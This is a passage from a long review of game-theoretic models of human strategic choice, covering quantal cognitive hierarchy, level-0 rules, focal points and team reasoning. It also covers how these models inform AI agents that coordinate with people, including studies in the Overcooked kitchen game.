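Nash equilibrium predicted play less well than all of these models on all but two datasets. In 82% of the games, at least one player chose an action that has zero probability in every equilibrium, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to add random errors to the equilibrium prediction before they could score it. Once they had fitted the size of the errors, well over half of the resulting prediction was random choice.

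### Two parameters are enough

In the fitted quantal level-k model, level-1 players had a precision of 0.16, but level-2 players behaved as if that precision were only 0.05. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that level-2 players expect a mixture of level-1 players and players who choose at random, whose play is very noisy on average. Quantal level-k cannot represent that mixture, so a low precision may have been the closest it could get to a cognitive hierarchy. Another possibility is that people misjudge others when they try to think two steps ahead, perhaps because it is tiring.

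They therefore compared 29 variants, which differed in the highest level allowed, in whether players considered one lower level or all of them, and in how many separate precisions the model had. The simplest quantal cognitive hierarchy, whose only parameters are a mean level and a precision, scored 110.5, while the original quantal level-k, with five parameters, scored 108.7. Per choice, the two models improve on guessing by about 20.1% and 19.8%, so accuracy is a weak reason to switch to the simpler one. Better reasons are that two parameters are easier to estimate than five, and that the simpler model's score barely changed from one split of the data to another. A seven-parameter version of quantal level-k scored highest of all, at 113.5, but its score was much less stable.

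Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter model, starting from a mean level of 1.12 and a precision of 0.20 with payoffs in US cents. At that precision, a person choosing between two options picks the one worth 10 cents more about seven times as often as the other. With these settings, the person's chance of choosing Joint in the Joint/Solo game is about 50% if a point is worth one cent and about 57% if it is worth ten cents. The AI should also choose Joint when this chance is at least 23%, and both figures are far above that.

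### How many steps ahead do people think?

Camerer and colleagues offered their mean level of 1.5 only as a reasonable guess, but later researchers often cited it as a finding. Wright and Leyton-Brown analyzed the pooled data and found a more than 99% probability that the mean was between 0.70 and 0.76. Only one of the ten datasets supported a mean near 1.5, and it was one of the smallest.

In the four games with more than five actions, the estimate was even lower, at 0.22. This suggests that the low estimates don't arise just because games with three actions have too few actions to tell the higher levels of reasoning apart.

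The mean level of 0.73 depends on how plain cognitive hierarchy treats mistakes, so it shouldn't be read as a measurement of how deeply people think. The model has no noise above level 0, so it can account for a thoughtful person's slip only by adding people who don't think at all, which lowers the mean. When the model also allows for noisy responses, the best-fitting mean for the same people rises to 1.12 and the share at level 0 falls from 48% to 33%. A designer who takes a mean level from one model and uses it in another will therefore get the wrong mix of levels.

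Even when the model allows for noise, about a third of people appear to choose without considering the other player. Quantal level-k put 32% of people at level 0 (95% interval 29% to 35%), 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Many economists assume the share at level 0 is negligible, and earlier estimates ranged from zero to about 40%. One of the higher estimates came from Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski, who had teammates send each other written arguments for a choice. They classified the reasoning and put between 20% and 42% of people at level 0, which makes it harder to dismiss the 32% as an artefact of curve fitting.

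### What do people do when they ignore the other player?

People who don't think about the other player need not choose at random. Someone might simply go for the largest number in the table. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, looked for rules that a level-0 player could apply using the payoffs alone, without predicting how anyone would pursue their own interests. Four of the rules they tried improved predictions for unseen games:

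- choose the action with the best possible outcome;
- choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad;
- choose an action that could lead to the most equal split;
- in a game where both players have the same options and payoffs, choose the action that would be best if the other player did the same.

In the resulting model, each rule adds weight to the actions it favours, and every action also receives an equal amount of extra weight. Wright and Leyton-Brown ignored any rule that favoured all the actions equally in a given game. Adding two more rules, one about regret and one about total payoff, made predictions worse because the model began to fit noise in the data.

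The four rules improved the predictions of level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal cognitive hierarchy, and level-k and cognitive hierarchy improved most. Quantal cognitive hierarchy still predicted best, but by a much smaller margin. Part of its earlier advantage may therefore have come from compensating for a poor model of level-0 play.

In a second version, the rules also depended on the size of the payoffs. This version predicted slightly better, and the estimated share of people at level 0 rose from 37% to 65%. If that estimate is right, most people in these experiments followed simple rules of thumb, and only a minority worked out a response to another player. But the estimate depends heavily on which rules of thumb the modeller allows, so the line between level 0 and level 1 is partly a matter of definition.

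The rule about equal splits had by far the largest weight, but it can't help a cooperative AI predict play in a common-payoff game, where every outcome is an equal split. The best-outcome rule, which had the second largest weight, does apply. In the Joint/Solo game, an AI that followed either the best-outcome or the worst-outcome rule would choose Joint. Even a slight tilt toward such rules at level 0 would switch a level-1 person from Solo to Joint, as the duplicate Joint button did.

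### Were the games typical?

Experimenters usually design games to distinguish between theories, so a collection of published games contains many cases that are hard to predict. *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2018) compared 86 laboratory games from Wright and Leyton-Brown's collection with 200 games that had random payoffs, played by 550 online workers. The most common choice was the level-1 action in 72% of the laboratory games and 87% of the random ones. Cognitive hierarchy achieved 50% of the possible improvement over guessing in the laboratory games and 78% in the random ones. If everyday situations are more like the random games, strategic behavior outside the laboratory may be easier to predict than the older studies suggest.

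Fudenberg and Liang also looked at nine laboratory games in which a machine-learning method correctly picked the most common choice and level-1 did not. Each game had an action with almost the same average payoff as the level-1 action but less variation in payoffs, and people preferred that action. Adding a parameter for risk aversion improved the level-1 predictions in both sets of games.

They also tried a simpler method, paying online workers to guess which action others would choose most often. In most cases, the crowd's guesses predicted play better than cognitive hierarchy did.

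### A larger test with 2,416 games

For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues generated 1,208 games with two actions per player. Counting each player's side separately gives 2,416 games, about 17 times as many as Wright and Leyton-Brown had. They recruited 4,900 people online, of whom 4,673 finished, and collected 93,460 choices. Each person played 20 different games, with a new partner each time and no feedback in between. The stakes were low, with one randomly chosen game paying a bonus of up to 50 cents.

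With this much data, the researchers could train a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoff table, without any theory of how people think. They measured other models against it using "completeness", which is a model's improvement over random guessing as a percentage of the network's improvement. A model that scores 100% predicts as well as the network, which was itself imperfect.

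Nash equilibrium scored 22% (24% in Zhu, Peterson and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same title). This overstates its accuracy, because the score measures only how well its predictions correlated with people's choices. In the preprint, its squared error was nearly twice that of a model that always predicted 50/50.

The preprint also gives completeness scores, in percent, for many versions of the behavioural models. In this table, each model adds a feature to the one in the row above.

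| | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-3 | Quantal response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | 77.5 | 76.5 | 75 | 76.5 |
| + risk aversion | 82 | 79 | 79 | 78 |
| + separate belief about the other player's noise | n/a | 86 | 86.5 | 86 |
| + noise that varies by game | 91 | 96 | 94 | 95 |

(A level-1 player expects a random partner, so there is no belief about the partner's noise to adjust.)

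The results vary a lot down each column but little across each row. Once a model includes noise in people's choices, it hardly matters whether it describes them as thinking one step ahead, three steps ahead, or all the way to equilibrium, even though researchers have argued for decades over these families of models. The depth of reasoning may matter so little partly because each player has only two actions in these games, so different chains of reasoning often lead to the same choice. The versions in the table also assume that everyone reasons at the same level, so they don't test how well a mixture of levels predicts play when noise is constant.

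For the last row, Zhu and colleagues used a neural network to set the precision for each game from its payoff table, then put that precision into the ordinary logit rule. The theory's structure stayed the same across games. Letting the mixture of levels vary by game as well raised completeness only from 96% to 97%.

Most of the benefit came from letting people's own noise vary by game. In the level-2 model, varying only that gave 94%, whereas varying only beliefs about the partner's noise gave 74%, which is worse than keeping both constant. People's fitted precision averaged 9.28, and the precision they attributed to their partners averaged 1.09. Wright and Leyton-Brown had found a gap in the same direction. Their explanation, which may also apply here, is that people who seem to underestimate their partners may be allowing for a mixture of partners, some of whom hardly think.

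### What makes a game hard?

A network that outputs a precision for every game is accurate but hard to interpret. To find out what it had learned, Zhu and colleagues used a regression that selects a few useful features from a long list. The regression produced a "complexity index" that anyone can calculate from a payoff table. People are likely to choose noisily in games with a high index.

Games scored as easier when they had an equilibrium that gave both players their highest possible payoff. They scored as harder when:

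- the player's highest possible payoff was large, especially compared with the other player's;
- payoffs varied widely;
- reaching a stable answer took more rounds of "if they do this, I do that";
- the player's two options were hard to compare.

The last of these is the average payoff gap between the two options across the other player's actions, ignoring which option is ahead, minus the difference between the options' average payoffs. In the Joint/Solo game, Joint is 6 points better for the person if the AI chooses Joint, and Solo is 7 points better if it doesn't, so the average gap is 6.5. The options' average payoffs, 5 and 5.5, differ by 0.5. The result is 6, so the person faces a real trade-off. If one option were 3 points better whatever the AI did, the result would be 0 and the choice would take little thought.

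Every common-payoff game has an equilibrium of the easy kind, because the best outcome for one player is also the best for the other. On this feature, at least, games of pure cooperation are on the easy side of the index. (Whether both players find their way to that outcome is another matter.)

The researchers checked the index on 500 new games with about 1,000 new participants. People took longer over games with a higher index and were less sure they had chosen well, but the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. The features explained only about a third of the variation in noise that the network had found. The index is good evidence that difficulty affects noise, but it only roughly predicts how much noise to expect in a particular game. Calculating it also requires a table of payoffs, which an assistant in a kitchen or office does not have.

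### Can a language model stand in for the theory?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people behave, so prompting one to play a person could be an alternative to fitting an equation. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They started from a game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they request, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A player who ignores the bonus asks for 20, a player who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, and so on. In the original experiment, about three quarters of the 108 students asked for 17, 18 or 19.

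Without further instructions, GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of runs, as if every player were level-1. Manning and Horton then wrote ten prompts, most describing people who reason to different depths, and found the mixture that best matched the students' choices. Nearly half the weight went to a prompt for someone who varies between levels 1, 2 and 3.

They tested this fixed mixture on 1,500 games randomly drawn from a family of 883,320. The games differed in the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, and some rewarded cooperation. After exclusions, 4,249 people each played one game. On average, the prompted agents gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without the prompts, 1.48 times as much as cognitive hierarchy, and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium with some random error added.

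The agents' advantage over random guessing was smaller, at 1.22 times, so cognitive hierarchy predicted these games worse than random guessing did. This is strange, because cognitive hierarchy easily beat guessing in Wright and Leyton-Brown's data. The likely cause is the version Manning and Horton used, which left out payoff-sensitive noise and set the mean level at 1.5, twice Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate. Manning and Horton had a fair reason for choosing 1.5, since it was the published recommendation and they wanted predictions that used no data from the new games. But Wright and Leyton-Brown had also published a recommendation, which included noise, and nobody knows how the agents would have done against it. Manning and Horton also added the comparison with cognitive hierarchy after registering their plan for the study.

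The experiment does support the narrower claim that a plain-English description of levels, tuned on about a hundred people, carried over to games with quite different rules, where a designer would have struggled to say what a level-0 player does. Agents that Manning and Horton built from historical figures or personality types matched the students poorly and did no better on new versions of the game.

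A later study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), examines repeated games. It hypothesizes that a language-model agent keeps the same level from the first round to the last, whereas people revise their beliefs as they see what others do. If so, agents that predict people's first attempts well could still be poor models of a person who is getting used to a partner.

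### Does a person keep the same level?

The comparisons so far concern populations, but an assistant usually works with one person. If that person's level were a stable trait, the assistant could measure it in one task and use it in the next.

The evidence is mixed on whether a person's level stays the same across games. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite several studies in which people's apparent levels were surprisingly stable, although these studies mostly used sets of similar games. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber ran a stricter test in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2015). They had the same people play two different families of games and estimated each person's level in both. The two estimates were uncorrelated, and knowing who reasoned further in one family did not help predict who would do so in the other. People's levels were fairly consistent within one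 family and inconsistent within the other.

Small changes may shift a whole population's choices. Manning and Horton repeated the shekel game with online workers, who chose a number from 1 to 10 instead of 11 to 20 and earned points. A fixed population of level-k players would have made the same choices as before, each lowered by ten. Instead, the choices were more evenly spread, and the most common one was two steps below the top of the range instead of three. The participants and the wording had both changed, so it isn't clear which was responsible.

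Fudenberg and Liang found that the best mean level for cognitive hierarchy also varied from game to game. It tended to be high in games with an obvious action. If levels counted steps of reasoning, it should be low in those games, since obvious choices should need fewer steps. A more natural explanation is that people make fewer mistakes in easy games, and that cognitive hierarchy can fit this only with a higher level. The results of Zhu and colleagues also support this explanation, since a model with everyone fixed at level 2 did almost as well as the neural network once noise could vary. An assistant that moves with its user from an easy task to a hard one should therefore expect more noise, and has little reason to trust a level it estimated in the first task.

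## Do the laboratory results hold for coordination games and for play with an AI?

The models in the two large comparisons predict choices mainly from payoffs, but when people work together, several arrangements often have equal payoffs, as in the kitchen. The players in those comparisons also faced other people, and they may reason differently about an AI.

### When payoffs give no guidance

Suppose two players each name heads or tails, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A level-0 player picks at random, so heads and tails are each worth 1/2 to a level-1 player. The level-1 player is indifferent and also picks at random, which makes the level-2 player indifferent too, and so on at every level. A cognitive hierarchy player expects a mixture of lower-level players, who all choose 50-50, so it is also indifferent.

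Quantal response equilibrium does no better. If p and q are the two players' chances of choosing heads, then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2p − 1)))

and p = q = 1/2 is a solution at every precision. When λ is above 2 there are two more solutions, which are mirror images. At λ = 3, for example, both players choose heads 93% of the time in one and 7% in the other. Nothing in the payoffs favours either, and the usual method of starting at λ = 0 and following the equilibrium upward can simply stay at 50-50. Wright and Leyton-Brown's payoff rules for level-0 players don't help, because they all rate heads and tails equally.

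These models therefore predict that people will match half the time with two options, or one time in m with m options. The American economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can do much better. He asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. In the heads-or-tails game, 31 of 44 people chose heads. In another game, three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, and 33 of 40 people chose ABC. At those rates, all three players would write ABC about 55% of the time, while three people choosing at random would agree less than 3% of the time.

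Economists call such a choice a focal point, an option that stands out enough that people tend to settle on it without communicating. Schelling's questions were informal, but Judith Mehta and colleagues later replicated the results in controlled experiments with money at stake.

### A taste for what stands out

One way to repair the models is to assume that level-0 players favour salient options, meaning those that catch the eye or come to mind first. In exact level-k, if level-0 players choose heads only 51% of the time, heads is the best response for level-1 players, and everyone above them chooses it too.

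With noisy choice, the result depends on the stakes. Suppose level-0 players choose heads 60% of the time. At λ = 1, the figure falls to 55% at level 1 and 52% at level 2, and the tilt toward heads fades at higher levels. At λ = 3, the figure rises to 65%, 71% and 77% over the first three levels and keeps rising toward 93%. A small tilt grows if λ is above 2 and fades if it is below. At the precision that Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend, λ = 2 corresponds to a prize of 10 US cents, so an ordinary laboratory prize should be large enough for a small tilt to grow.

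The designer still has to decide what stands out. *A notion of prominence for games* (2021) suggests measuring the prominence of a label by how often it occurs in a large body of text, such as Google Books. This fixes the level-0 rule before anyone plays, but it only works for labels that are words. A robot choosing where to put down a plate would need some other measure.

### "What should we do?"

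The other explanation is team reasoning, which the economist Michael Bacharach helped to develop. A person asks what the two players should do, instead of predicting what the other will do, and follows the rule that would work best if both followed it.

Suppose two people each pick one of four squares, three blue and one red, and both want to pick the same one. If both follow the rule "pick the red square", they always match. If both follow "pick a blue square", they match one time in three, and with "pick any square", one time in four. Team reasoners therefore pick red, even if neither particularly likes red. In the heads-or-tails game, "pick heads" and "pick tails" work equally well, so the players need a shared reason to favour one, such as the habit of saying "heads or tails" in that order.

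According to *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* (Crawford, 2018), economists have defined team reasoning only for pure coordination games, in which the players just have to match each other's choices. The definition could easily be extended to other common-payoff games by saying that each person does their part of the best joint plan. In the Joint/Solo game, a team reasoner chooses Joint because 10 is the highest payoff available, whereas a level-1 person chooses Solo. But in the two-dish kitchen, the person would have to work out that pausing for a turn means "sandwich", which is a difficult inference to make while cooking.

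Cognitive hierarchy and team reasoning both predict that people will match on salient options, so distinguishing the two explanations requires games in which the option people would pick on impulse is not the one that best helps them match. Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested the explanations against each other in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010). Crawford cites their work as evidence that the use of team reasoning varies between countries. If so, an assistant that relies on one explanation everywhere will misjudge some of its users.

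### Small conflicts of interest

Focal points can stop working when the players' interests differ even slightly. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that people often coordinated on salient labels when the payoffs were equal. In one game, described in the paper's web appendix, each player imagined a University of Chicago student as their partner and chose which of two Chicago skyscrapers to go to. Coordination dropped sharply when each option paid a different player slightly more. In some two-option games, a payoff difference of about 2% was enough to make people match less often than if they had chosen at random.

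Level-k can explain how people could do worse than if they chose at random. Suppose level-0 players ignore the labels and choose whichever option pays them more. A level-1 player expects this and chooses the partner's favourite. A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner and chooses their own favourite. A pair therefore matches only if one player is at level 1 and the other at level 2. If a share s of people are at level 1 and the rest are at level 2, the chance of a match is 2s(1 − s), which is never more than 50%. With a 70-30 split it is 42%.

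Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the size of the prize. In games with equal payoffs, larger prizes made people more likely to coordinate on the salient label, as the noisy version of salience-based level-k predicts. In games with unequal payoffs, prize size made no difference, and coordination rates were close to what level-k predicts. They concluded that how players reason depends on whether the payoffs are symmetric.

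Focal points work in games with a common payoff, which an assistance game has by definition. But the common payoff is an assumption about the person. If someone slightly prefers the arrangement in which the robot carries the heavy pan, the game has a small conflict of interest, and the robot may be wrong to count on the obvious arrangement.

### Does one level-0 rule fit different games?

If salience explains coordination, the same level-0 rule should work in other games with the same labels. *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2014) tested this with students at the University of East Anglia. Players saw a row of four or eight labelled boxes with one odd one out, such as "love", "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Eighty students played coordination games, in which both players won if they chose the same box, and "discoordination" games, in which both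 won if they chose different boxes. Another 200 played hide-and-seek, in which the seeker won if the boxes matched and the hider won if they didn't.

If level-0 players favour the odd box by any amount, and equally in every role, level-k makes the predictions in the middle columns of this table. The last two columns show how often people actually chose the odd box.

| Role | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Four boxes | Eight boxes |
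|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | odd | odd | odd | odd | 79% | 76% |
| Discoordinator | other | odd | other | odd | 23% | 15% |
| Hider | other | other | odd | odd | 15% | 9% |
| Seeker | odd | other | other | odd | 28% | 25% |

For instance, level-0 players favour the odd box, so a level-1 seeker looks there and a level-1 hider avoids it. A level-2 seeker expects the hider to avoid it and looks elsewhere. The pattern repeats from level 5.

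Of the three roles other than coordinator, exactly one chooses the odd box at each of levels 1, 2 and 3, and all three choose it at level 4. These roles should therefore choose the odd box at least 33% of the time on average, whatever the mix of levels. If we allow for the errors that coordinators made, this minimum falls to 31% with four boxes and 28% with eight. The observed averages were much lower, at 22% and 16%.

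People were still very good at the coordination games. At those rates, both players in a pair would choose the odd box around 60% of the time, even with eight boxes. In nine of the 12 rows where the odd box had unpleasant associations, and in all 24 other rows, most coordinators chose it. So they seem to have looked for what was distinctive more than for what they liked, which fits team reasoning, although a level-0 player might also notice an unpleasant word first.

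The experiment only partly tests the models in the laboratory comparisons. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues tested level-k but not cognitive hierarchy, though they argued that cognitive hierarchy needs a portable level-0 rule just as much. They also modelled errors as mistakes about which box stood out and didn't consider errors that become rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff, so the result doesn't rule out every quantal version of the models.

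Crawford replies that level-0 behaviour need not be the same in every role, because even a naive player can tell a matching game from a hiding game. Crawford also cites earlier hide-and-seek experiments by Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller. When the boxes read A, B, A, A, both hiders and seekers favoured the third box, apparently the least noticeable, and seekers favoured it even more than hiders did. Equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium predict the same behaviour in both roles. Level-k can explain the difference, because level-1 hiders choose the least noticeable box and level-2 seekers look for them there.

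Hargreaves Heap and colleagues had already argued that this success was unimpressive. They counted 18 patterns the hide-and-seek data could have shown, and found that some plausible level-k model would have fitted seven of them. In the most similar games they ran themselves, seekers favoured the inconspicuous middle box but hiders did not. Crawford answered that counting patterns treats them all as equally likely, and that the rival theories can't explain the difference between hiders and seekers at all.

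The two sides disagree less about coordination than this exchange suggests. Crawford accepts that team reasoning is the most promising model of pure coordination, and proposes a hybrid in which people use team reasoning in some games and level-k in others. This hybrid seems to be the best reading of the evidence, but nobody has yet worked out which kind of reasoning people use in which games. Until someone does, a designer who fits a level-0 rule in one task should expect to refit it in the next, even if the options on the screen are the same.

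### Can an AI find a focal point?

An AI that learns only from payoffs has no reason to prefer the red square to a blue one. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with a card game in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*. Each player holds five cards, each with a number and a letter, and can see the other's hand. One player, the hinter, knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. Both score if the partner guesses the target. People naturally show a card that resembles the target. They can also reason by exclusion: if the hinter holds 1B and 3C and the partner holds 1B and 2A, showing 3C must mean the target is 2A, because the hinter would have shown 1B if the target were 1B.

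Ma and colleagues trained agents by self-play, pairing them with copies of themselves. Agents with standard neural networks invented arbitrary codes and scored close to chance when paired with agents from separate training runs. The researchers then gave the network the number and letter of each card it could play, alongside the cards on view, to let it compare them directly. Agents with this design settled on one of two codes. In one, a hint meant the card most similar to it, and in the other, a card with nothing in common with it. Pairs that used the same code scored almost perfectly, while mixed pairs scored almost nothing.

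The new design cut a vast number of possible codes down to two, but payoffs could not settle which of the two to use, just as they can't in the heads-or-tails game. Ma and colleagues reported that agents with this design reached human-level performance with human partners, without any human training data. People's preference for similarity settled which code to use, and a designer who knows of that preference can choose the agent that shares it.

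### Do people reason differently about an AI?

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds-of-the-average guessing game. Each student played for a £3 prize, once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

The students' average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against the language models. The share who chose 0, the equilibrium, was 4.2% against students and 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it. Four said they expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize, which is surprising because cooperation doesn't make the prize any bigger.

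Both language models chose 50, so the students who thought they would reason deeply were wrong. The mistake didn't hurt the students' results, since any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. They also got no feedback until the end of the experiment, so the study can't show how quickly people would correct such a belief.

The difference between 29 and 23 is less certain than it looks, because every student played against people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several rounds before they played this game against people. In those sessions, the average difference was only about 4 points and was not statistically significant. The share of zeros still rose by a similar amount, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but with 54 students the rise was only marginally significant. The experiment took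 place in April 2024, and people's expectations of AI may have changed a lot since then.

Still, the result fits an earlier finding about human opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. A person's apparent level therefore depends partly on how sophisticated they think the other player is. A mean level fitted to play between people reflects their beliefs about human opponents, so it may be wrong when the partner is a machine.

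Barak and Costa-Gomes warn that assumptions based on human-only data may fail in mixed groups, and they list coordination games among the settings that still need testing. A guessing game is a poor substitute for a coordination game because its players compete, and a player who expects a smarter opponent guesses lower. In a common-payoff game, expecting the AI to be smarter could make a person rely on it more, or leave them less sure what it will do.

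This gives designers a reason to model the person's own noise separately from their beliefs about the partner, as Zhu and colleagues did in their best models. The noise seems more likely to carry over to play with an AI, while the beliefs need to be measured again. In the Joint/Solo game at λ = 0.5, a person who thinks the AI is 70% likely to choose Joint chooses it themselves 74% of the time. If they think the AI is only 10% likely to choose Joint, they choose it about 5% of the time. The AI should switch to Solo once the person thinks it is less than about 35% likely to choose Joint, so a person's distrust of the AI can change the AI's best response even when the person's precision stays the same.

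In a pure coordination game, the person also has to believe that the AI notices the same things they do. New Yorkers can expect each other to think of Grand Central as a meeting place, but they may not expect a robot to. An assistant that can speak can easily get around this by saying where it is going, which the players in these experiments could not do.

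## How well did noisy rationality predict and help people in Overcooked?

Noisy rationality did badly in a simplified version of the 2016 video game *Overcooked*, partly because it assumes that people repeat a mistake only by coincidence. This is the game AI researchers have mostly used to study cooperation over many choices. Cooking with someone takes hundreds of choices in a row, while most of the laboratory games end after one, and the human model has to predict a person who walks about, waits and gets in the way.

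### A kitchen for two

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) introduced the research version of Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At every time step, each player moves in one of four directions, uses whatever is in front of them, or stays still.

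There are five standard kitchens. In Cramped Room, the players easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they do best if they agree whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise. Asymmetric Advantages places each player closer to a different part of the job. In Forced Coordination, neither player can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

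Carroll and colleagues built the game because existing games had not been designed to make coordination hard. The game is simple enough for agents to learn by trial and error, and later researchers could use the same code and recordings of human play because both are public. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

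### Self-play against a copy of human play

Self-play had already produced programs that beat experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation, because a partner's mistake hurts both players, whereas an opponent's mistake leaves the agent better off than it expected. In their example, an agent chooses a path worth 8 points if the person continues correctly, but the person makes a mistake and they get 1, the lowest score in the game.

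To test this, they recorded pairs of people playing, with 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen. They split the recordings into two sets and used behaviour cloning on each, training a network to predict a player's next action. They used one clone as a partner for training agents and the other as a human proxy, which stood in for people when they tested the finished agents.

Agents trained by self-play, or in a population of three AI agents, scored very well with partners trained the same way but much worse with the proxy. An agent trained to respond best to the training clone clearly outscored both with the proxy. The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play).

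The self-play agents failed because they had settled on one way of playing. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots and waited for soup from it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with their human partner until the human gave way.

The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people learned to work around an inflexible partner. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, many because the person was obstructing the agent, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the difference from self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

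Training with a clone may instead have helped because a clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, which could prepare an agent for a wider range of situations whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because the population-trained agents should have had the same benefit and still did badly. But a population of three is not very varied, and they accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

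### No better than guessing

None of those agents used noisy rationality. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tested how well noisy rationality predicted a player's next action at every step, using Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing together in the Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination kitchens. It did no better than random guessing in all three. A model trained to imitate people from separate recordings did far better.

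Laidlaw and Dragan's explanation is that noisy rationality treats each deviation from the best action as independent of the others. They used the version that applies the logit rule to whole trajectories. If the goal is known, that version makes a prediction that depends only on the current situation:

P(a_t | s_1, a_1, …, s_t) = P(a_t | s_t)

Here s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is the action. Suppose a player takes the long way round the counter five times. The model treats these as five independent mistakes, so its sixth prediction is the same as its first. But people tend to repeat their mistakes, out of habit or because they haven't noticed the shorter way. In the recordings, players returned to the same spot and made the same inefficient move several times in one game, while the model kept predicting the efficient one.

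Two details weaken this result as evidence against noisy rationality. First, most of the recorded actions were "stay", and many of these pauses probably reflect how fast people can press keys more than bad decisions. The recordings run at more than six steps per second, and few people can keep up that pace for three minutes. Second, when Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions, noisy rationality predicted better, though still not as well as the clone.

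They also did not fit the precision, λ, to people. They set it to 10, which was about as low as it could go before the simulated player stopped delivering soup. The model guesses randomly at λ = 0, so a λ fitted to the recordings would have predicted them at least as well as random guessing. But the fitted model might have been useless as a training partner. A soup takes dozens of correct steps, and a player with enough independent noise to match people's step-by-step choices may never finish one, even though people do finish soups while making many inefficient moves.

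### A distribution over habits

Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy was to apply the logit rule to policies instead of trajectories:

P(π) ∝ exp(λ J(π))

J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. They call this distribution over policies the Boltzmann policy distribution. It describes a person who sticks to one way of playing, probably a good one. An assistant doesn't know which policy the person has, so it starts with the whole distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts.

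In their example, a commuter can take route A, B or C to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. Noisy rationality still predicts B on day five, while the policy distribution predicts A.

An invented example shows how quickly the update works. Suppose every commuter takes their usual route 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. Since B is shortest, it is the usual route for 80% of commuters, and A and C are each the usual route for 10%. On day one, the chance that a commuter takes A is 13.5%. After one trip by A, the probability that A is their usual route rises from 10% to 67%. After four trips by A, it is above 99.9%, so the chance that they take A on day five is about 90%. A model with independent errors that also starts at 13.5% would still predict 13.5% on day five.

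The exponential rule doesn't determine how consistently people act, so Laidlaw and Dragan had to assume that, before taking rewards into account, people are more likely to follow policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. When they relaxed this assumption, predictions got worse.

A game like Overcooked has too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network to generate them. The network takes the state of the kitchen and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. The training favoured policies that scored well and differed from one another. They then sampled 50,000 policies, recorded a game with each, and trained a second network to predict a player's next action from the game so far. Its predictions are roughly those that Bayes' rule would give. None of the training used human recordings, but the designer has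 to know what the players are trying to achieve.

The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted people nearly as well as the clone did, using only what it had seen of the current three-minute game. The "stay" actions inflate this result too. Laidlaw and Dragan repeated the procedure with random policies that ignored the reward, and these seemed to predict about as well, mainly because they kept predicting "stay". When the "stay" actions were excluded, the random policies predicted badly, while the Boltzmann policy distribution still had a cross-entropy similar to the clone's, though it picked the right action slightly less often. So knowing that the players want soup does help to predict their other actions.

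### From prediction to partnership

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained an agent to cooperate with each human model and tested all the agents with a human proxy. The agent trained with noisy rationality tended to do poorly, while the one trained with the policy distribution did consistently better, and almost as well as an agent trained with a clone of real players.

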